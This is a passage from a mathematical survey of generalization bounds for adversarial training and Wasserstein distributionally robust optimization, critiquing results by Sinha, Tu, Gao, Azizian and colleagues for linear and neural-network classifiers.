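The condition also limits the strength of the attack. At an unconstrained maximum, the gradient of the loss equals $2\lambda(x'-x)$, so if the loss is $G$-Lipschitz, the attack moves no input farther than $G/(2\lambda)$, which is less than $G/\beta$. When $\lambda$ is too small to meet the condition, the method becomes a heuristic like PGD training. In the experiments, the method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks and did worse against large ones.

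Training with a fixed penalty on the adversary's perturbations does not fix the radius, which is instead measured as the average squared distance that the adversary moves the training inputs. At this radius, the first two terms of the certificate exactly equal the worst-case training risk. Sinha and colleagues also show that this average differs from its population value by an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ for a model with $k$ parameters.

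They tested the certificate on a convolutional ELU network trained on MNIST, for which the adversary's problem was strongly concave at 98% of the training images. The plotted certificate, which omits the complexity term, stayed above the estimated worst-case test loss. This shows that worst-case training loss was a good guide to worst-case test loss, but it doesn't show that the full bound is small. They acknowledge that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use.

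As an alternative, it applies the dual form to held-out test images. This gives an upper bound on their average robust loss with no complexity term, so the method works much like running a verifier on test data.

### The attack as a transport map

*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) uses the Wasserstein ball to study the ordinary pointwise attacker. For a given classifier, the attack sends each $(x,y)$ to $(x^*,y)$, where $x^*$ is the worst-case input. This map turns $P$ into a distribution $P'$, and the robust risk under $P$ is the ordinary risk under $P'$. Because $P'$ depends on the classifier, the standard theorem doesn't apply to it. But no input moves farther than $\varepsilon$, so $P'$ always lies in the Wasserstein ball around $P$, and the worst-case risk of order 1 bounds the robust risk from above.

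Let $\lambda^+$ be the lowest price at which moving any training example would bring the adversary no net gain. Setting $\lambda=\lambda^+$ in the dual form makes the worst-case training risk at most the unattacked training loss plus $\lambda^+\varepsilon$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\tilde R(g)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ng(x_i,y_i)+\lambda^+\varepsilon+\frac{48}{\sqrt n}\int_0^\infty\!\sqrt{\log N_\infty(\zeta)}\,d\zeta+\frac{12\sqrt\pi\,J\Delta}{\sqrt n}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

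where $J$ is the length of an interval that contains the best price for every loss in the class.

For linear classifiers, the term with $J$ does not vanish at $\varepsilon=0$, although Tu and colleagues say it does, which would recover the usual bound without an attacker. The range of possible dual multipliers shrinks to a point for each loss separately, but the theorem needs one interval for the whole class, and different losses have different multipliers. A linear classifier with all weights zero has a constant loss and a multiplier of zero, while others have positive multipliers.

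Linear classifiers allow a direct comparison with the ARC. For the hinge loss with $\|w\|_2\le M$, inputs of length at most $B$, and an $\ell_2$ attack, the covering term above becomes $144MB\sqrt d/\sqrt n$. The exact linear theorem, with the usual doubling, gives $M(2B+\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$. For 784 pixels and a small attack, the transport bound is about 2,000 times larger. The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from covering the ball of weight vectors, as in the deep-network bounds that count parameters. Tu and colleagues recognize this weakness and suggest that Rademacher complexity might remove it, and it does for linear classifiers.

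The training terms differ too. An attack raises the hinge loss only on examples with a worst-case margin below 1, but the penalty $\lambda^+\varepsilon$ applies in full even if almost every example is safely classified.

The penalty is larger still because Tu and colleagues let the adversary flip a label, counted as a distance of 1, which the attacker in the original problem can't do. If $\|w\|_2=1$ and an example has margin 3, flipping its label raises the hinge loss from 0 to 4, so $\lambda^+$ is at least 4. With fixed labels it would be at most 1. So a confident correct prediction makes the bound worse. Forbidding label flips fixes this, but the bound still starts from the unattacked training loss and so doesn't directly control the robust gap.

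### Balls that must contain the true distribution

Wasserstein balls can also be used to bound the population risk when there is no attacker. If the ball around the training sample contains the true distribution $P$, the worst-case training risk is at least the ordinary population risk. This holds for every loss at once, with no complexity term, but the ball has to be large to contain $P$. In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Rui Gao (2020) credits this approach to Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn, who use a radius of order $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$.

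The exponent reflects how sparsely a sample fills a high-dimensional space. Balls of radius $t$ around $n$ training inputs cover a volume of order $nt^d$, so a typical new input is about $n^{-1/d}$ away from the nearest training input. In ten dimensions, halving this distance takes 1,024 times as much data. For $d=784$ and $n=60{,}000$, $n^{-1/d}$ is still 0.99.

Gao shows that the ball doesn't need to contain $P$. It only has to be large enough for the worst-case training risk to exceed the population risk for the losses in the class. For order 1, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ adds at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ to the training risk, where $\|g\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and adds exactly that much if the loss keeps its steepest slope far from the data. If $P$ has bounded support of diameter $\Delta$, a single loss fixed in advance satisfies, with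 probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$\mathbb E_P\,g\le\mathbb E_{P_n}g+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{2t}n}\,\|g\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}.$$

A radius of $\Delta\sqrt{2t/n}$ is therefore enough for that loss, whatever the dimension.

To cover a class with $k$ parameters, Gao needs a radius of order $\sqrt{k\log n/n}$, and the guarantee then holds up to an error of order $1/n$. More generally, the theorem requires that, for every $Q$, $W_m(Q,P)$ be at most a constant times the square root of the relative entropy of $Q$ with respect to $P$. For some classes, a localized Rademacher complexity, restricted to losses that vary little with the input, removes the dependence on $k$ as well.

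Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, eliminate the leftover error for balls of order 2. With high probability, the worst-case training risk is an upper bound on the population risk for every loss in the class, provided the radius is above a threshold of order $1/\sqrt n$ and below a limit that barely depends on $n$. A larger ball also protects against changes in the data. For some $\varepsilon_n$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, the same training quantity bounds the risk under every $Q$ with

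$$W_2(P,Q)^2\le\varepsilon(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_n).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_n=0.02$, the bound covers shifts of up to 0.089, including pointwise attacks of that size. It again bounds the robust test risk, not the robust generalization gap.

The upper limit exists because an adversary with a large enough radius can move all the data to a point where the loss is greatest. In the two-point example, moving both inputs to 1 takes a root-mean-square distance of 0.72. Beyond that radius, the worst-case risk of order 2 is 1 regardless of the data.

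Azizian and colleagues assume a compact input space and twice-differentiable losses whose derivatives are bounded and Lipschitz. They also assume that the mean squared gradient stays above some positive constant across the class, which excludes constant losses. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) extends the exact guarantees to general transport costs and function classes without requiring the radius to lie in a special range.

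### Penalizing concentrated attacks

The bounds with finite $m$ don't directly cover the $\infty$-ball, which corresponds to the pointwise attacker. Wang and colleagues keep this ball but penalize attacks that concentrate on a few perturbations. They subtract from the adversary's objective $\eta$ times a divergence between the attack and one that spreads each example uniformly over its perturbation set. The soft maximum described earlier is the case where the divergence is relative entropy. Another choice of divergence limits how much the attack can concentrate, which gives the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the perturbation set.

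The earlier covering argument for the soft maximum works for any of these divergences, because the penalty depends on the attack, not the loss. Dudley's integral then gives the same complexity bound as for the robust loss. Wang and colleagues give generalization bounds for linear and neural-network classes.

However, a small penalized loss does not guarantee robustness. The penalty is never negative, so the penalized loss never exceeds the robust loss and can be far smaller. For example, if a network misclassifies one millionth of a perturbation set by volume, averaging the 0–1 loss over the worst 1% of the set gives 0.0001, while the robust loss is 1. In thousands of dimensions, the inputs that fool a network can easily occupy such a small fraction of the volume.

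### Applying the bounds to neural networks

Lee and Raginsky work out their bound for a single neuron with squared loss and weights in the unit ball. For $m=1$, the complexity term includes a part that grows as $\sqrt d$, because the proof covers all $d$ weights. They also treat functions built from a Gaussian kernel, a much richer class. With ten-dimensional inputs and a kernel as wide as the radius of the input space, the constant in front of $1/\sqrt n$ exceeds $10^{24}$.

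Tu and colleagues cover networks of any depth with several classes. If $s_j$ caps the spectral norm of layer $j$ and $M_j$ its Frobenius norm, the main complexity term for 1-Lipschitz activations is

$$\frac{288\,Bh}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left(\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\sqrt{\frac{M_j}{s_j}}\right)^2.$$

This bound on the robust risk of deep networks appeared four years before the weight-cover bound on the ARC, but it uses the unattacked training loss plus $\lambda^+\varepsilon$. Like the weight-cover bound, it grows with the width. A matrix's Frobenius norm is at least as large as its spectral norm, so the squared sum is at least $L^2$. For ten layers, this makes the term at least about fifty times larger than the corresponding term in the spectral-norm version of the weight-cover bound.

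The certificate of Sinha and colleagues holds for any bounded loss, including the ramp loss of a ReLU network, as long as we can compute or bound $g_\lambda$. We can use the weight covers from the earlier sections to evaluate the certificate's complexity term, since the covers are accurate at every input of bounded length. The resulting bound still grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it is uninformative for networks with more weights than training examples.

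The smaller radii have the same problem. Gao's version for neural networks trained with a gradient penalty requires losses with Lipschitz gradients, which rules out ReLU. The general covering version allows ReLU for Wasserstein order 1, but its radius depends on the number of weights. For the earlier ten-layer network with 2.36 million weights and 50,000 examples, that radius is at least 9.7 times the diameter of the data. A ball that large contains every distribution on the data's support, so its worst-case risk is at least the largest loss on that support.

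The theorem of Azizian and colleagues does not depend explicitly on the number of parameters, but its smoothness assumptions exclude ReLU networks. The theorem also doesn't cover a class of smooth networks restricted only by upper bounds on norms, because that class includes the network with all weights zero.
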